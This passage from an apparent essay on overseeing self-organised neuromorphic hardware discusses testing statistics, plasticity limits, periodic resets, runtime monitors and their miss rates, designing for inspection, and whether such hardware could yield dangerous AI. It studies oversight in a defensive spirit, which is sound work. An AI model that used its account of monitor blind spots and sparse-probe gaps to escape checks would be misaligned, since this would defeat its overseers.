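so after n tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%. Getting it down to one in a million takes 3 million tests, which would last nearly four years at 40 seconds each but only about four hours at 5 milliseconds.

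The owner of a software model can divide these tests among a thousand copies. Testing a thousand nanowire samples would put an upper limit on the average failure rate of devices made with that recipe, but any one sample could fail much more often. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that one test doesn't affect the next, and that the device doesn't change.

A proof of stability can justify some of these assumptions. In one simulated nanowire network at a low driving frequency, differences between two copies shrank at a rate of 2.6 per second, or by a factor of a million in about 5.3 seconds. If a physical device did the same, a tester who waited that long under the same signal could treat each test as a fresh start. But the device would also lose its memory of earlier inputs within those seconds, so it couldn't do tasks that need a longer memory. A stable device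 can also be reliably wrong, as a heart monitor would be if it always settled into silence.

Munigety puts this trade-off in a formula. If γ is the damping, and a training signal stops being useful once it fades to a fraction ε of its original strength, training can reach back no further than

H = (2 / γ) ln(1/ε).

With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 50 time units at the lowest damping that avoided chaos and 15 at a damping about three times as high. In the simulations, the benefit of training the physical network disappeared at a delay of about 11, far sooner than the formula predicts. These results come from one small simulated system, so the numbers probably don't transfer to nanowires.

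Limits on plasticity are easier to impose, but they may guarantee less than they seem to. In the nanowire digit experiment, the readout used 3,920 weights for each digit. Suppose every signal is at most 1 volt and learning can change each weight by at most 0.001. A digit's score could then change by up to 3.92 if all the changes acted in the same direction, but would typically change by only about 0.06 if they were random. A guarantee has to allow for the larger figure. Tightening the limit strengthens the guarantee but makes the device less able to adapt to a new user.

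Periodic resets keep a device closer to the version that passed its tests. A digital chip can reload saved weights, and an engineer could do much the same with the gate voltages of a transistor circuit. A nanowire mesh can only be left idle until its short-term memory fades, which won't repair a broken wire. If each idle period lasted 260 seconds and the owner reset the mesh once an hour, it would be out of use about 7% of the time. A reset also erases any useful adaptation since the last one, unless someone tests the adapted state and approves it as the new starting point.

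A runtime monitor checks the device while it works and switches to a simpler system when something looks wrong. If a device fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, one use in 100,000 leads to an undetected failure. The miss rate is hard to measure because testers need realistic failures to try the monitor on. The main drawback is false alarms. If a sensor takes one reading a second and the monitor raises a false alarm once every 1,000 readings, it would interrupt its user about 86 times a day.

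Monitors can track internal activity as well as outputs. *Rare Events, Real Signals* trained a classifier to use the firing of a network's ensembles to recognise images altered to fool the network. In a nanowire device, a monitor would have only the electrode signals.

### Designing for inspection

Engineers could also build devices that are easier to inspect. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) proposes a spiking network made of separate modules, each of which separates one class from all the others (the one-versus-all approach). If the network mistook a 5 for an 8, an inspector could begin with those two modules instead of searching the whole network. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, expect a hierarchy of levels to make large neuromorphic systems easier to explain.

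Splitting a nanowire mesh into modules would help only if the modules were very small. A ring of 16 electrodes gives only enough readings for about 104 junctions. That many junctions would fit in a square about 10 micrometres wide, but the wires are 20 to 50 micrometres long. The maker would need shorter wires or a much sparser mesh, and might lose some of the collective behaviour that makes a large mesh useful.

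Keeping all the learning in the readout needs less wiring, but it can reduce performance. Munigety compared networks with trained springs to networks in which only the readout was trained. When the task was to recall an input from one step earlier, the networks with trained springs were right every time and the readout-only networks were right 88% of the time. At delays longer than about 11 steps, the readout-only networks did better. The readout-only design, which is easier to audit, may therefore also perform better on tasks that need a long memory.

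If a manufacturer of self-training circuits lacks the space to connect every edge to an instrument, it could connect a random sample of edges. This would reveal widespread drift but would probably miss a single important change.

### Growth in devices and in measurement

Kudithipudi and colleagues chart the size of neuromorphic systems from a perceptron machine of around 1960, with 520 neurons, to Intel's Loihi 2 with 1.15 billion and SpiNNaker2 with 5.2 billion. They expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. From the perceptron machine to Loihi 2, the number of neurons doubled about every three years. These are all designed systems, so their growth is weak evidence of how quickly self-organised hardware is growing.

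There seems to be no similar chart for measurement, but the experiments allow a rough comparison.

| | Devices and tasks | Measurement and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowire networks | Handwritten digits with 93.4% accuracy in 2023 | 16 edge probes and 2-millimetre detail in both 2023 and 2026 |
| Self-training circuits | 16 edges in 2021 and 32 in 2023; 13,664 transistors in simulation in 2026 | Every voltage readable on the 32-edge circuit; clear maps for a simulated network without hidden nodes |
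| Neuron cultures | Pong in 2022, Doom in 2026 | One electrode for 800 to 1,000 cells in DishBrain, one for about 3,100 neurons in the CL1 |
| Spiking networks | 1.15 billion neurons on Loihi 2 systems | Exact explanations of simulated networks with 8 to 128 hidden neurons in 2026 |

The physical self-organised devices have grown slowly. Much of the recent progress on harder tasks has come in simulation, where researchers can read everything. Some measurements of the physical devices have become faster, but their resolution has barely improved. The gap between what the devices contain and what researchers can measure was already very large, and for neuron cultures it has widened by this measure. The tasks are also hard to compare, because the surrounding software contributes an unknown share of the performance in the Doom task.

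Designed spiking chips have grown quickly in size, while exact explanations remain limited to tiny networks. But engineers can in principle read the chips' weights, so they mainly lack software and methods of analysis. Nanowire researchers need both of these and a new instrument.

### Is the hardware too far behind to matter?

One objection to all this work is that neuromorphic hardware is developing too slowly to affect the future of AI. Rager and Webster raised this objection in 2023 but did not answer it. They wrote that they knew of no published forecast and would welcome one.

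Evidence from 2025 mostly supports it. *Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search* (2025) describes event-driven hardware as still emerging and not widely adopted. *Neuromorphic Computing for Embodied Intelligence in Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that current systems have trouble scaling to complex real-world workloads. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), analogue devices vary so much that they often need calibrating chip by chip, which complicates mass production. Self-organised devices would have an extreme form of this problem.

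The situation had changed little by 2026. *The Neural Division of Labor* still calls training spiking networks directly notoriously resource-intensive, and none of the self-organised or self-training devices is close to competing with GPUs on large language models.

Kudithipudi and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare neuromorphic computing to deep learning just before AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success set off deep learning's rapid expansion. AlexNet ran on only two GPUs, so they argue that a breakthrough in neuromorphic computing could also begin on a small system. This is possible, but one success is weak evidence for another, and they also say that clear predictions are difficult. AlexNet also used GPUs that were already in mass production. Before a breakthrough on a hand-made mesh could spread, someone would have to find a way to manufacture the mesh, which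 would give inspectors some warning.

The objection is therefore strong against the claim that self-organised hardware will soon produce a dangerously capable general AI. It is weaker for small devices with a narrow job, which would have to compete with a GPU only on energy use.
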